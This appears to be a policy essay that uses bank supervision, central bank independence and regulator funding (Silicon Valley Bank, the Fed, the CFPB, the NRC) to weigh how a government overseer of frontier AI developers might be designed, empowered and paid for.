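Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, is a useful test of supervision because its supervisors knew about many of its weaknesses. Between 2019 and 2021 its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its 2023 review, supervisors rated the bank's management satisfactory throughout, even though they repeatedly noticed poor risk management.

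A larger and more experienced team took over in 2021. In November it sent the bank six findings about its preparations for heavy withdrawals. It also considered lowering the bank's governance rating, but officials decided they didn't yet have enough support for a downgrade, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before. They lowered the rating in August 2022, which would normally lead to an informal enforcement agreement. The Federal Reserve and California's bank regulator were still drafting that agreement on 9 March 2023, when depositors withdrew over $40 billion. California closed the bank the next morning.

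The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* notes that supervisors could have taken stronger action in May 2022 by recommending an enforcement action that limited the bank's risk-taking while it repaired its controls. They held back partly because the bank was profitable and its weaknesses had not yet caused losses. An AI overseer could easily make the same mistake about a popular model that has not yet hurt anyone.

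Explanations for the delay differ. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure since about 2018 to reduce burdens on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. No formal policy required this. Michael Barr, who led the review, had succeeded the official in charge during the shift. BankRegBlog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called such conclusions the review's most interesting and most nebulous.

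Jeremy Newell, representing a trade association of large banks, told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that the supervisors had plenty of power but had used it on the wrong things, behaving like management consultants. The Fed's list of findings partly supports him. Of the 31 findings open when the bank failed, only seven concerned withdrawals or interest rates, the risks that brought it down, while about a dozen concerned computer systems and data.

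More staff might have helped, but by December 2022 the team had 15 full-time members, as many as some of the teams Bennett holds up as models. Tarullo, a former Fed governor, notes that the failings persisted under appointees of both parties. He thinks supervision is prone to occasional serious failure even when the people in charge want it to be strict, because superiors find it hard to see what supervisors are doing and detailed instructions discourage judgement.

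One remedy would be to discourage delay by requiring a developer to stop work on a model if it had not fixed a serious fault by a set date, unless the AI overseer granted more time. If the overseer did nothing after that date, work would pause, whereas at Silicon Valley Bank the supervisors' inaction let the bank carry on. The list of faults would have to be short, or a trivial paperwork finding could halt a useful product.

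### Whether supervisors deserve a central bank's independence

The opposite worry is that supervisors with this much power answer to nobody. In *The Independence of Central Bank Supervision*, the law professor Christina Parajon Skinner argues that the Fed's independence over interest rates has spread to its supervision without good reason. She considers supervision an executive power and thinks the president should be able to dismiss senior supervisors over policy disagreements.

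Her case rests on differences between the two jobs. Supervisors can coerce people by fining a bank or barring a banker from the industry. The law does not define their aim of keeping banks "safe and sound", and they need not publish the evidence behind a judgement. Some of their standards come from informal international committees that Congress does not instruct. A single vice chair sets the supervisory agenda, whereas a committee of twelve votes on interest rates. Supervision has also tended to follow the president's agenda, focusing on financial stability under Barack Obama, lighter rules in Donald Trump's first term and climate risk under Joe Biden.

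Skinner reports that Powell and Barr have defended independent supervision. Powell said it lets the public trust that politics does not influence supervisory decisions, and Barr said it arguably also protects against some forms of capture by industry. But another former Fed chair, Ben Bernanke, said in 2010 that people should not assume the independence of monetary policy extends fully to the Fed's other work.

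The record under three presidents is awkward for both sides because it suggests that independence did not keep politics out of supervision, and that presidents already had much of the control Skinner wants them to have. The remaining dispute is mostly about the treatment of individual firms. A president who could dismiss supervisors at will could demand leniency for a friend's bank. Conti-Brown finds that presidents have more often wanted troubled banks spared than punished, to avoid a crisis while in office.

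Skinner's points about coercion and vague aims apply to an AI overseer at least as strongly as to the Fed, and the Supreme Court's *Cook* ruling does not establish that Congress may shield such powers from the president. A reasonable compromise would let elected politicians decide how strict supervision should be, while protecting the staff who judge particular companies. Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026) proposed something similar in the *Wall Street Journal*, where they called bank supervision the best framework for overseeing frontier AI. Under their proposal, the president could remove the leaders, but expert staff would be insulated from daily political pressure. *Experts Everywhere*, a post on the blog A Plebe's Site that quotes the article at length, objects that bank supervisors missed the failures of 2023 and that the government cannot keep secrets. Both objections have some merit,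 but the post offers no other way for the government to find out what the companies are doing.

### Guarding against companies and governments at once

Unlike a central bank, an AI overseer would have to guard against company insiders as well as the government, and protections against one can leave it more exposed to the other. The overseer needs courts and police, which the government controls, to search a company that resists. But it also needs independence from the government to resist a president who wants to use a dangerous model against opponents, and it might need the cooperation of the company's staff.

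Someone might also take control of the overseer. A president could install a loyal chief who ignored the government's use of a model and found faults only in the models of unfriendly companies. A captured central bank does serious harm, but people notice rising prices, and a later government can reverse the policy. Misuse of an AI overseer might stay secret and could help the people responsible stay in office.

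Restricting the overseer to supervision somewhat limits what someone could gain by taking it over. They could obstruct companies and see their secrets, but would not automatically get a working model. This protection would shrink if the overseer had more direct control over the models.

### Making the overseer more of a custodian

#### State-owned computing power

If the state owned the large data centres, an overseer that ran them could cut off a model without waiting for its developer. It would know when a large training run started and could limit how many copies of a model ran at once. Developers could still move a copy of the weights to machines elsewhere. The greater danger is that the overseer would decide which companies could compete, and a government that took control of the data centres would have what it needed to run its own models. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a milder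 version in which licensed companies track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. This would give a supervisor better information but leave the machines privately owned.

#### Shared custody of weights

A developer could encrypt a model's weights and divide the key among three holders, perhaps the company, the overseer and a court. Cryptographers know how to divide a key so that any two holders can unlock the weights but none can alone.

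Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of being corrupt in a given year, independently of the others. A single holder then has a 10% chance of misusing the weights. If two of three keys are required, at least two holders must be corrupt, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Requiring all three keys reduces this to 0.1%, but then any one holder can block legitimate use. If each is unavailable or unreasonable 10% of the time, the model can't be used 27% of the time.

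The three key holders might not fail independently, since a government that could threaten all of them would defeat the scheme. Putting one key in another country would reduce that risk. The scheme also needs secure chips, because an engineer with access to the unlocked weights could copy them. If the chips required new approval every day, the holders could stop a model by withholding approval, much as the Fed acts through its own accounts. Any two holders could also threaten to cut off all the model's customers unless their demands were met.

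#### Caps on training compute

A compute cap limits the computing power that a developer may use to train a model. By itself, it is another rule for a supervisor to enforce. It would become closer to central bank money if chips would not work in a large training run without a permit that only the overseer could issue.

A cap on computing power has the advantage of working before a model exists and before anyone depends on it. But methods improve, so a fixed cap gets looser over time. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability halved each year, after three years the same cap would allow abilities that once required eight times as much. The overseer would have to keep lowering the cap and watch models that gain ability from extra computing after training. Caps can also protect the companies already in the lead, and an overseer that hands out scarce permits can reward its friends.

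#### Public ownership of a developer

A government that bought a developer could appoint its directors and order them to open its records. But ownership would not make the managers candid, and it would not extend to rival companies. It would also give the government direct control of a frontier model, which is one of the dangers an overseer is supposed to guard against. When Britain nationalised the Bank of England in 1946, the Treasury gained the power to give it directions, and the Bank did not gain operational independence until 1997.

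#### A lever that can only stop

Some of these arrangements let the overseer use a model, while others only let it stop one. State data centres and public ownership would give a corrupt government much of what it needed to use AI for itself, but one share of a divided key would not.

Hadfield's proposed registry is also closer to a brake. Developers would have to register their most advanced models before deploying them, and businesses would face penalties for buying an unregistered one. If customers' software checked the registry each time it called a model, the overseer could halt the model's sales by suspending its entry, without asking the developer to act. This would be faster than the six-step order and much less useful to anyone who took control of the overseer, although that person could still suspend the models of a favoured company's rivals. Suspension would not by itself stop a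 developer from running the model on its own computers, so inspectors would still have to go inside the company.

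## Value choices and the case against insulating them from politics

Even an overseer that could only stop a model would have to decide when the danger outweighed the benefits lost by stopping it. Scientists can estimate the danger, though not well, but how much danger people should accept in return for new medicines or cheaper software is a question of values. In a democracy, voters usually answer such questions through the politicians they elect. This objection to copying central bank independence would hold even if the overseer's staff were brilliant and honest.

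### Tucker's seven tests

In his book *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed seven tests for when an unelected body may hold power. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them. He argues that a legislature should insulate an agency from everyday politics only after wide public debate, and only if the agency's job passes all seven tests.

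| Tucker's test | Setting interest rates | Blocking or shutting down AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | Yes, as an inflation rate | Only in general terms |
| Public preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost | Mostly | The cost is major, but preferences are still forming |
| There is a problem of credible commitment | Yes | Yes for shutdowns, much less for testing |
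| The tools should work, and outside experts can judge them | Mostly | Uncertain |
| The agency will not make big choices about distribution, values or political power | Disputed | No |
| The legislature can oversee the agency and the system it runs | Yes | Harder, because much of the evidence is secret |
| Society can give officials prestige that ties them to the goal | Yes | Possibly |

Tucker deliberately left expertise off the list. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he points out that experts can publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. If ministers don't understand AI, that is a reason to give them good advisers. Insulation helps only when the public broadly agrees on a goal and doubts that politicians will stick to it. Tucker notes that nobody seriously campaigns for high inflation or more financial crises, whereas support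 for environmental policy is divided. AI is more like environmental policy, since people who all want to avoid a disaster disagree about how likely one is and what they would give up to prevent it.

The fifth test exists because commitment problems occur throughout government. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, once argued that the case for an independent Fed applies equally well to many other policies. Tucker replies that the public does not want independent agencies to make big choices about distribution or basic values. His reply is more an appeal to intuition than a proof, but it fits current practice, since few democracies let expert committees set tax rates.

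Tucker adds rules for designing an agency once it has passed the tests, and two of them would be awkward for an AI overseer. He says an agency should not be able to impose ruinous fines, but a shutdown order could ruin a company that depended on one model. He also says an agency with several goals should rank them strictly, pursuing the second only after meeting the first. If the first goal were "prevent AI disasters" and the second "allow useful AI", the overseer would have to block every model that carried any risk. The ranking makes sense only if the law sets an acceptable level of risk.

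The Fed does not pass every test either. Money and Banking notes that the Fed's goals are unranked and that no law specifies how rare financial crises should be. It still finds the case for the Fed's independence compelling because the commitment problem is so clear. An AI overseer would face a weaker commitment problem, so there would be less reason to make it independent despite the tests it fails.

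### Jobs for politicians and jobs for officials

In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, the economists Alesina and Tabellini (2004) asked whether politicians or bureaucrats, meaning unelected officials, would do a job better. In their model, a policy's result depends on talent, effort and luck, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Politicians want results just good enough to win re-election, while bureaucrats want to look as talented as possible to fellow professionals.

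Let T be how widely talent for the job varies and L how widely luck varies, both as standard deviations. The reward for a little more effort is then

- T² / (T² + L²) for the bureaucrat
- 1 / √(2π(T² + L²)) for the politician.

Suppose L is 1. On an easy job, where talent varies little and T is 0.5, the bureaucrat's reward is 0.20 and the politician's is 0.36, so the politician works harder. On a difficult job, where T is 1, the bureaucrat's reward rises to 0.50 and the politician's falls to 0.28, so the bureaucrat works harder. This is because results now reveal more about talent, which the bureaucrat wants to show, while the politician's re-election depends more on things effort can't change. Testing frontier models is a difficult job in this sense.

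Politicians can be the better choice when the public may change its mind. A bureaucrat keeps working to a mandate written in advance even after the public's priorities change, while a politician follows the voters. Alesina and Tabellini give this as a reason to keep foreign policy with politicians, noting how American preferences changed after 11 September 2001. An AI mandate could become outdated just as quickly. Alesina and Tabellini suggest letting politicians set and revise the bureaucrat's mission, as the British government does with the inflation target, but warn that some fields are too complicated for anyone to write a useful mission.

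Their other results also support dividing the work of an AI overseer between bureaucrats and politicians. Bureaucrats do better where powerful interests have a lot at stake or politicians are tempted to think short-term, and both conditions hold for AI. Politicians do better where a good policy has to compensate the people who lose from it. An overseer that delayed a medical model could do nothing for the patients waiting for it, whereas a legislature could pay for other treatment or research.

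In the 2007 version of the paper, Alesina and Tabellini consider a policy that divides a cake among three voters. A politician needs two votes, so two voters get half each and the third gets nothing. A bureaucrat instructed to divide the cake equally would be fairer, but one with no instructions might divide it in any way. They cite a study of India, where a nonpolitical commission divided money among the states more in line with official aims of fairness than a commission that included politicians did. An independent AI overseer might likewise apply a rule about access to powerful models more fairly than a minister would, but somebody would still have to write the rule.

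### Four decisions that depend on values

People who agreed on every fact about a model could still disagree about these decisions:

- How much risk of catastrophe to accept. Someone with an incurable illness may accept a risk that a healthy person finds reckless.
- How to weigh a delay against the medical or economic benefits that people lose by waiting.
- Who gets access to the strongest models. A model that finds software flaws helps its first users repair their systems, and everyone else stays exposed for longer. Anthropic made a choice of this kind when it restricted its most capable model in April 2026.
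- Whether a developer may publish a model's weights. Publication lets researchers and poorer countries run and adapt the model without anyone's permission, but nobody can take the weights back if criminals use them.

A hypothetical decision shows how much can depend on values. Suppose a new model would speed up medical research. Delaying it by six months for more tests would cut the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people from 0.3% to 0.2%. The delay would also lead to the deaths of 15,000 patients whom the model's discoveries would have saved.

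Cutting the chance by 0.1 percentage points saves 10,000 lives on average (0.001 × 10 million). Whether that justifies the delay depends on how one counts.

| Way of counting | Delay saves | Delay costs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every death counts the same | 10,000 | 15,000 | Release now |
| Deaths in a disaster count double | 20,000 | 15,000 | Delay |
| Years of life, if disaster victims lose 40 each and patients lose 10 | 400,000 | 150,000 | Delay |

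The second row might appeal to someone who thinks 10 million deaths at once are worse than the same number spread over many years, because so many sudden deaths could also bring down governments and economies. The choice changes if a death in the disaster counts for more than 1.5 times as much as a patient's death. Skill in machine learning doesn't help anyone decide whether the right figure is 1.2 or 2.

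Officials can also conceal value choices in their estimates. An official who wanted the delay could count every death equally but estimate that the tests would cut the risk by 0.2 points instead of 0.1, which would save 20,000 lives on average. Nobody can measure such a small chance well enough to prove the official wrong. A law that left only the factual estimates to experts might therefore still let them make the decision.

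Interest-rate setters face a milder version of the same problem when they weigh jobs against inflation, but they can reverse a mistake at the next meeting.

### Whether central banks already make such choices

Some critics think central banks are a bad precedent because they already make value choices without enough democratic control. Downey (2025), a political theorist at Cambridge, distinguishes control from accountability. Congress can hold the Fed to its mandate, but independence is meant to stop legislators from steering policy as it is made. Downey is not persuaded that money is too complicated or too important for legislators, since they can also declare war, raise taxes and send people to prison.

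According to Just Money's *Current Scholarship*, her alternative in *Our Money* (2024) is "iterative governance", in which a legislature regularly uses its power over policy and so employs experts without being ruled by them. Chris Hughes replies in *Banking on Democracy* that Congress already does much of this. Since 1980 it has changed which banks the Fed regulates, how the Fed carries out monetary policy and which companies the Fed may lend to. Hughes thinks constant direction from Congress would take up time and make the Fed less effective.

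His examples show that Congress still controls the Fed's powers, but Downey's complaint is about the choices the Fed makes within those powers. In *The Central Banking Episteme*, Conti-Brown (2025) gives a reason to take that complaint seriously. Central bankers with the same technical training still disagree about what to do, and he thinks ideology guides their decisions where training does not settle them. He considers their work political, though he finds almost no evidence that American central bankers are partisan.

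The historian Adam Tooze goes further, calling the Fed "a very undemocratic institution" in an essay republished by Public Seminar (2025). He objects that business interests help choose the heads of its regional banks, who hold five of the twelve votes on interest rates (Commonweal). This objection has been weaker since 2010, when the directors who represent banks lost their vote in the choice. It would apply more strongly to a FINRA-style AI body with industry members on its board. Tooze wants a more democratic politics of money, but concedes that opening it to wider contest is risky if the other side might win.

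In *The Unaccountability Trap in Government*, Molly Nixon (2026), a fellow at the Cato Institute, argues that when politicians don't control the decisions voters care about most, voters have less reason to elect serious people, and politicians become passive. If so, an independent AI overseer would make legislatures worse at dealing with AI. The argument is plausible, but Nixon offers no comparison to support it. American politicians have always controlled war and criminal justice, and it is far from obvious that voters choose more carefully on those subjects.

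#### Bailey's defence

In *The institutional form of independent central banks* (September 2026), Bailey answers critics of this sort with the political philosopher Brian Barry's distinction between competing interests and public goods. Democracies exist partly to settle people's competing interests, whereas a public good is valuable to the public as a whole because everyone shares it. Bailey counts stable money and a resilient financial system as public goods. He accepts that interest rates affect borrowers and savers differently, but says the aim is to favour neither, and he traces a central bank's authority to the elected representatives who set its objectives.

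Avoiding an AI catastrophe is a public good in the same sense, since everyone would share the safety. But people can agree that something is good and disagree about how much to give up for it. Someone who loses a job because interest rates rose gives up more for stable prices than a saver does. In the example of the six-month delay, everyone gets the extra safety, but 15,000 patients die because of the delay. Barry's distinction helps to justify an independent body that pursues safety, but it does much less to justify letting that body decide how much to give up for it.

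Bailey also cites Montesquieu's view that institutions can restrain the powerful only after they gain standing in society, which takes time. He says that central banks lack deep social roots and must avoid becoming identified with any one interest. The Bank of England was closely tied to one party, the Whigs, in its early years, but it has had since 1694 to build a reputation. A new AI overseer might have to make its most disputed decisions before it has any reputation.

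#### Independence from whom

Tucker also defends central bank independence with an argument that does not depend on everyone sharing the same interests. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he argues that a president who could create money could spend it without asking the legislature for taxes. An independent central bank that answers to the legislature prevents this, so on this view independence protects the legislature's power from the president.

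Downey also sees good reasons to keep the Fed independent of presidents, and objects only to independence from the legislature. Tucker disagrees with her about the legislature, but both support independence from presidents, which is a useful principle for AI. An overseer that answered to the legislature and not to the president could expose the government's misuse of a model while leaving value choices to elected politicians. In the United States, the *Slaughter* ruling probably limits such a body to inspecting and reporting.

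Alesina and Tabellini's 2004 paper suggests that even an official who decides nothing would help by telling voters what politicians are doing. Voters can then judge the politicians better, which gives the politicians a reason to think further ahead.

### Can a legislature say how much risk is acceptable?

Defenders of an independent overseer can reply that politicians would decide how much risk to tolerate and experts would apply that decision, as with Britain's inflation target. Tucker has suggested something similar for finance, where a law could set a maximum expected frequency for crises as bad as that of 2008. American nuclear regulation is a good test of whether legislators will set such limits.

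Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety, but did not say how much risk that allowed. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, traces the NRC's safety goals to the recommendations of the presidential commission that investigated the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to an NRC history, the agency's advisory committee and several industry bodies proposed goals of their own. In an early draft, the NRC presented its own preliminary views on "the acceptable level of risks" and on how to trade safety against cost. It adopted a final version in 1986.

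The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set two numerical objectives. For an average person near a nuclear plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. The risk of a fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, so the first objective allowed a yearly risk of prompt death of about 5 in 10 million.

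The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goals show that a public body can state a tolerated risk in terms that voters understand. Tucker thinks legislators should be able to explain to voters what they have delegated, and "a thousandth of your ordinary risk of a fatal accident" is easy to explain. But Congress, which had the authority to choose a number itself, left the job to the experts. Unelected commissioners chose the number and issued it as a policy statement, not a binding rule. It still influenced how the NRC decided whether to require improvements at existing plants.

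The nuclear formula would also leave out much of what people fear about AI. Applied to all 340 million Americans, a yearly risk of 5 in 10 million allows an average of 170 deaths a year. An AI disaster that kills a million people would meet this standard if its yearly chance were about one in 6,000, because the average is the same. Someone who thinks a single catastrophe is much worse than scattered deaths would find that absurd. A legislature would have to settle the same question of weight as in the six-month delay example before it could adopt such a standard for AI.

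The level of risk a regulator tolerates can also change without a vote in the legislature. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the rule that plants keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", while leaving the exposure limits unchanged, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). Deciding how much a plant should spend to reduce a risk already within the limit is a value choice. The American Institute of Physics reported that the proposal was one of more than 20 rules the NRC put forward in response to a presidential order.

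Legislators might be better at making concrete decisions than at setting a probability. They could ban developers from publishing the weights of any model with certain named abilities, and leave the overseer to judge whether a model has them. They could also decide who gets early access to a model that finds software flaws. For delays, they could require the overseer to publish its estimate of the danger separately from how heavily it weighed that danger, and let an elected minister change the weighting. The minister would have to defend the choice in public, though the overseer could still build its own values into the estimate.

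### Who the public wants to decide

Americans seem to want both elected government and independent experts involved. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. A little over half thought the government should write the rules for AI companies, and about as many wanted the companies to agree on shared rules. Nearly three quarters wanted independent experts to run safety tests, far more than chose the government or the companies.

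This support for government rules exists alongside considerable distrust. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. People with these doubts might welcome an independent overseer. But asking people who should run the tests does not show who they think should decide how much danger is acceptable.

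Longer discussions with small groups of citizens could get closer to an answer. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen people over three weekends to discuss AI in the European Union, but they produced general recommendations, not a level of acceptable risk. A year earlier, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Only about half of these principles matched Anthropic's own, which suggests that a developer's values are a poor guide to the public's.

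A future assembly could work through a case like the six-month delay and say how much more a death in a disaster should count. Its members would be unelected, like the overseer's staff, so the legislature would still have to vote on their answer.

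## Paying for an AI overseer

An overseer that can refuse a company or a president needs income that neither can easily cut off. The Fed has that kind of income because it issues money. An AI overseer would have to get its funding from a legislature, the companies it oversees or another institution, and any of them could use that funding as leverage.

### How the Fed pays for itself

The Fed buys government bonds with money it creates and collects interest on them. It pays interest on banks' reserves but none on banknotes. The difference between what it earns and what it pays covers its running costs and a dividend to its member banks, and the rest goes to the US Treasury. Economists use the term seigniorage for the income from issuing money at little or no interest.

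Banknotes alone earn the Federal Reserve more than five times its running costs. At the end of June 2026, it had $2.42 trillion of notes outstanding, and its securities were earning about 2.6% a year (Federal Reserve, 2026). At that rate, the securities held against the notes earn about $62 billion a year.

Interest on reserves can turn the profit into a loss. The Fed had bought trillions of dollars of bonds at low fixed rates, and in 2022 it began raising the rate it paid on reserves to fight inflation. In 2024 it paid $226.8 billion in interest and received $158.8 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Says Operating Losses Down in 2025 as Interest Expenses Fell* (2026). The Fed lost $77.6 billion that year and $18.7 billion in 2025.

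An ordinary company would subtract such losses from its capital and might go bankrupt. The Fed instead records a "deferred asset", the amount of future profit it will keep before it pays the Treasury again. If it loses $10 billion one year and earns $4 billion the next, the deferred asset rises to $10 billion and then falls to $6 billion, and the Treasury gets nothing in either year. Taxpayers bear the cost, but the Fed can always pay its staff because it pays by crediting accounts.

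The Fed returned to profit in the first half of 2026.

| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Interest received | 84.8 |
| Interest paid | −65.4 |
| Running costs | −5.5 |
| Other income | 0.2 |
| **Profit** | **14.1** |
| Used to reduce the deferred asset | 8.0 |
| Paid to the Treasury | 5.2 |
| Dividends to member banks | 0.9 |

The Treasury received some money because the twelve regional Reserve Banks keep separate accounts, and some were already back in surplus. The deferred asset was still $235.5 billion. At the pace of those six months, the Fed would need about 15 years to clear it, though a change in interest rates could shorten or lengthen that considerably.

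### Why an AI overseer has no such income

An AI overseer would produce test results, approvals and orders, and nobody needs to hold those the way people hold money. It could auction something scarce, such as the chip permits that might enforce a compute cap. But then its budget would depend on demand for the activity it was supposed to restrain, and it could pay for more staff by allowing more training.

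Central banks face a similar temptation, since they could earn more by creating more money. Handing their surplus to the treasury weakens that temptation, because officials cannot spend the extra earnings. An AI overseer could also hand over its auction proceeds, but it would then need another source of income.

### The bureau that borrowed the Fed's money

Congress has already given central bank money to a body that is not a central bank. In 2010 it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance. Each quarter the bureau's director tells the Fed how much money is "reasonably necessary", and the Fed must hand it over, up to a yearly cap. The Fed has no say in how the bureau spends it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026) calls this arrangement unique among financial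 regulators. Most of the others funded outside Congress's annual budget rely on fees or investment income.

Lenders argued that the arrangement took away Congress's constitutional power over spending. In May 2024 the Supreme Court disagreed, 7–2, holding that a standing law of this kind is a valid appropriation even though Congress does not vote on the amount each year. A permanent funding law for an AI overseer would probably survive the same challenge.

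Congress could still change the amount after the ruling. The original cap was 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for rising employment costs. In July 2025, fourteen months after the bureau won in court, Congress passed a budget law that lowered the percentage to 6.5%. This reduced the cap for that fiscal year from $823 million to $446 million.

By then the bureau's leadership had become the larger threat. In February 2025 President Trump fired its director and later made Russell Vought, the White House budget director, its acting director. Vought told the Fed that the bureau needed no more money that year and ran down its savings from $350 million in April to $115 million in September. An acting director in Trump's first term had also requested no money for one quarter of 2018.

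#### The dispute over "combined earnings"

By law, the bureau's money comes from the Fed's "combined earnings". On 7 November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the government legal advice, concluded that "earnings" meant profits. On this reading, the Fed had no earnings to give the bureau because it was losing money.

On 30 December Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled that "earnings" meant revenue, not profit. Banking Dive reported her point that transfers had continued after the Fed's losses began in 2022. According to Fortune (2025), she called the profit reading an "unsupported and transparent attempt" to starve the bureau. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) replied that her reading creates a constitutional problem of its own. The profit reading is not absurd as a matter of language, but it would make consumer protection depend on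 whether the Fed had recently raised interest rates, which is unrelated to the amount of fraud.

In March 2026 a second judge permanently barred the bureau from relying on the Justice Department's opinion (Goodwin, 2026, *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory*). In September a third judge found the attempt to halt the funding unlawful and unconstitutional (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). The Fed's return to profit has also weakened the argument in practice, though an opponent could still point to losses the Fed has yet to make up.

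The bureau is receiving money again, but less than before. In *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4*, Vought (2026) requested $51.7 million solely "to comply with" a court order and added that the bureau could do its job with much less. The Federal Reserve (2026) paid three days later. Vought had requested nothing in the first quarter of that fiscal year, $145 million in the second and $75.8 million in the third. The year's total of $272.5 million was less than 60% of the reduced cap and just over a third of what the bureau received in fiscal 2024.

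Both parties want to change the law again. Vought urged a House committee in July to restrict the bureau's funding further (Law360, *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*). All 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee back a bill to restore the money and lock it in (Berry (2026), *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). A court-approved agreement with the staff union froze mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry (2026), *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

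#### How durable borrowed money is

The bureau's funding has survived a hostile director. Judges could order Vought to request money because a permanent law required the transfers. They would have had much weaker legal grounds for that order if the bureau had relied on an annual appropriation and Congress had let it lapse.

But someone has to request borrowed money, and the president can choose who that is. The Fed doesn't have this problem because it has its own income. An AI overseer funded with borrowed money would do better with an automatic transfer, with the amount and date set by law, so that the money arrives whether or not the overseer's chief wants it. A chief determined to do nothing could still leave the money unspent, but would have to explain the growing balance to Congress.

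### Appropriations and levies

Governments pay for their AI testing bodies out of general taxation. Britain's AI Security Institute has had about £66 million (roughly $90 million) a year. Congress allowed up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 for its American counterpart, the Commerce Department body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

An annual appropriation gives elected politicians a regular chance to review an agency's work, and they can forbid particular activities as well as cut the total. This is useful when the agency is making choices about values, but it also lets politicians retaliate when the agency finds something embarrassing about the government's own use of a model. They can do so with a small cut to an obscure budget line, which attracts less attention than a dismissal.

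The usual alternative is a levy, a compulsory fee on regulated firms. Three regulators show how differently levies can work.

| Regulator | Approximate yearly budget | Who pays | Who approves the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA (US brokerage firms) | $1.5 billion | More than 3,200 firms | Its own board, though the SEC can suspend a fee change |
| Financial Conduct Authority (UK financial firms) | £780 million in 2025–26 | About 42,000 firms | Its own board, after consulting the firms |
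| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (US) | $940 million in fiscal 2024 | Licence holders pay over four-fifths, taxpayers the rest | Congress, every year |

A levy shifts a regulator's costs from taxpayers to companies, but it does not by itself make the regulator independent. Although reactor owners pay most of the nuclear regulator's costs, Congress still decides each year how much it may spend. Freeing a regulator from the annual budget requires a separate rule about who sets that amount.

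A levy also makes the overseer dependent in a new way on the firms that pay it, if those firms can leave. Before 2008, American banks could choose among several federal supervisors by changing their type of charter, and the supervisors were funded by the banks' fees. Washington Mutual provided 12–15% of the income of the Office of Thrift Supervision, according to a later Senate investigation. The office's examiners found hundreds of serious problems at the bank, but their superiors were reluctant to force it to fix them. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the office. Fees were probably not the only reason for this leniency, since supervisors with safer incomes were lenient too.

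### Five companies and one bill

A frontier AI overseer would have far fewer companies to charge than a bank regulator does. Suppose an American overseer has a budget of $200 million a year, a little over twice that of the British institute, and the law divides the bill among five developers by how much computing power each uses for training.

| Developer | Share | Normal bill | Bill if A leaves | Bill if A and B merge |
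|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $80m | none | $130m (A and B together) |
| B | 25% | $50m | $83m | |
| C | 20% | $40m | $67m | $40m |
| D | 10% | $20m | $33m | $20m |
| E | 5% | $10m | $17m | $10m |

Developer A's share is about three times Washington Mutual's. The developers spend far more than these sums on a single data centre, so A would gain little from a lower bill, but it might benefit a great deal if the overseer were short of money.

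If A contests its fee and withholds payment while the courts decide, the overseer loses 40% of its income. A reserve of half a year's budget, $100 million, would cover the gap for 15 months, but a determined company could keep a lawsuit going longer. The law could prevent this by making companies pay first and argue afterwards, as taxpayers often must. The overseer would still need a reserve in case it lost and had to refund the fee.

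If A and B merged, the overseer's total income would stay the same, but one company would pay 65% of it. Under a flat fee of $40 million per company, the merger would cut the overseer's budget by a fifth.

If A leaves, everyone else's bill rises by two-thirds, and the remaining four have good reason to lobby for a smaller overseer. Similarly, as nuclear reactors closed in the 2010s, owners of the remaining ones complained that they were paying for a regulator built for a larger industry, and in 2018 Congress limited the annual fee per reactor. An AI developer could not avoid the fee by moving abroad if it applied to anyone selling to American customers. But a developer would stop paying if it gave up frontier training, or if it went bankrupt after a serious accident, when the overseer would have the most work to do.

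A worse flaw in the formula is that the overseer could lose income by restricting a company's training. If it ordered A to stop training for a year, A's use of computing power would collapse, and its fee would fall by up to $80 million. Basing each fee on the company's size over the previous three years would reduce the loss, and a law requiring the Treasury to cover any shortfall would eliminate it.

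Another remedy is to find more payers. If 200 large businesses that use frontier models paid $500,000 each, they would cover half the budget, and A's share would fall to 20%. But those businesses would dread a shutdown almost as much as A would, so this would make the overseer depend less on one company without giving it payers who wanted it to be strict.

### Separating who pays from who evaluates

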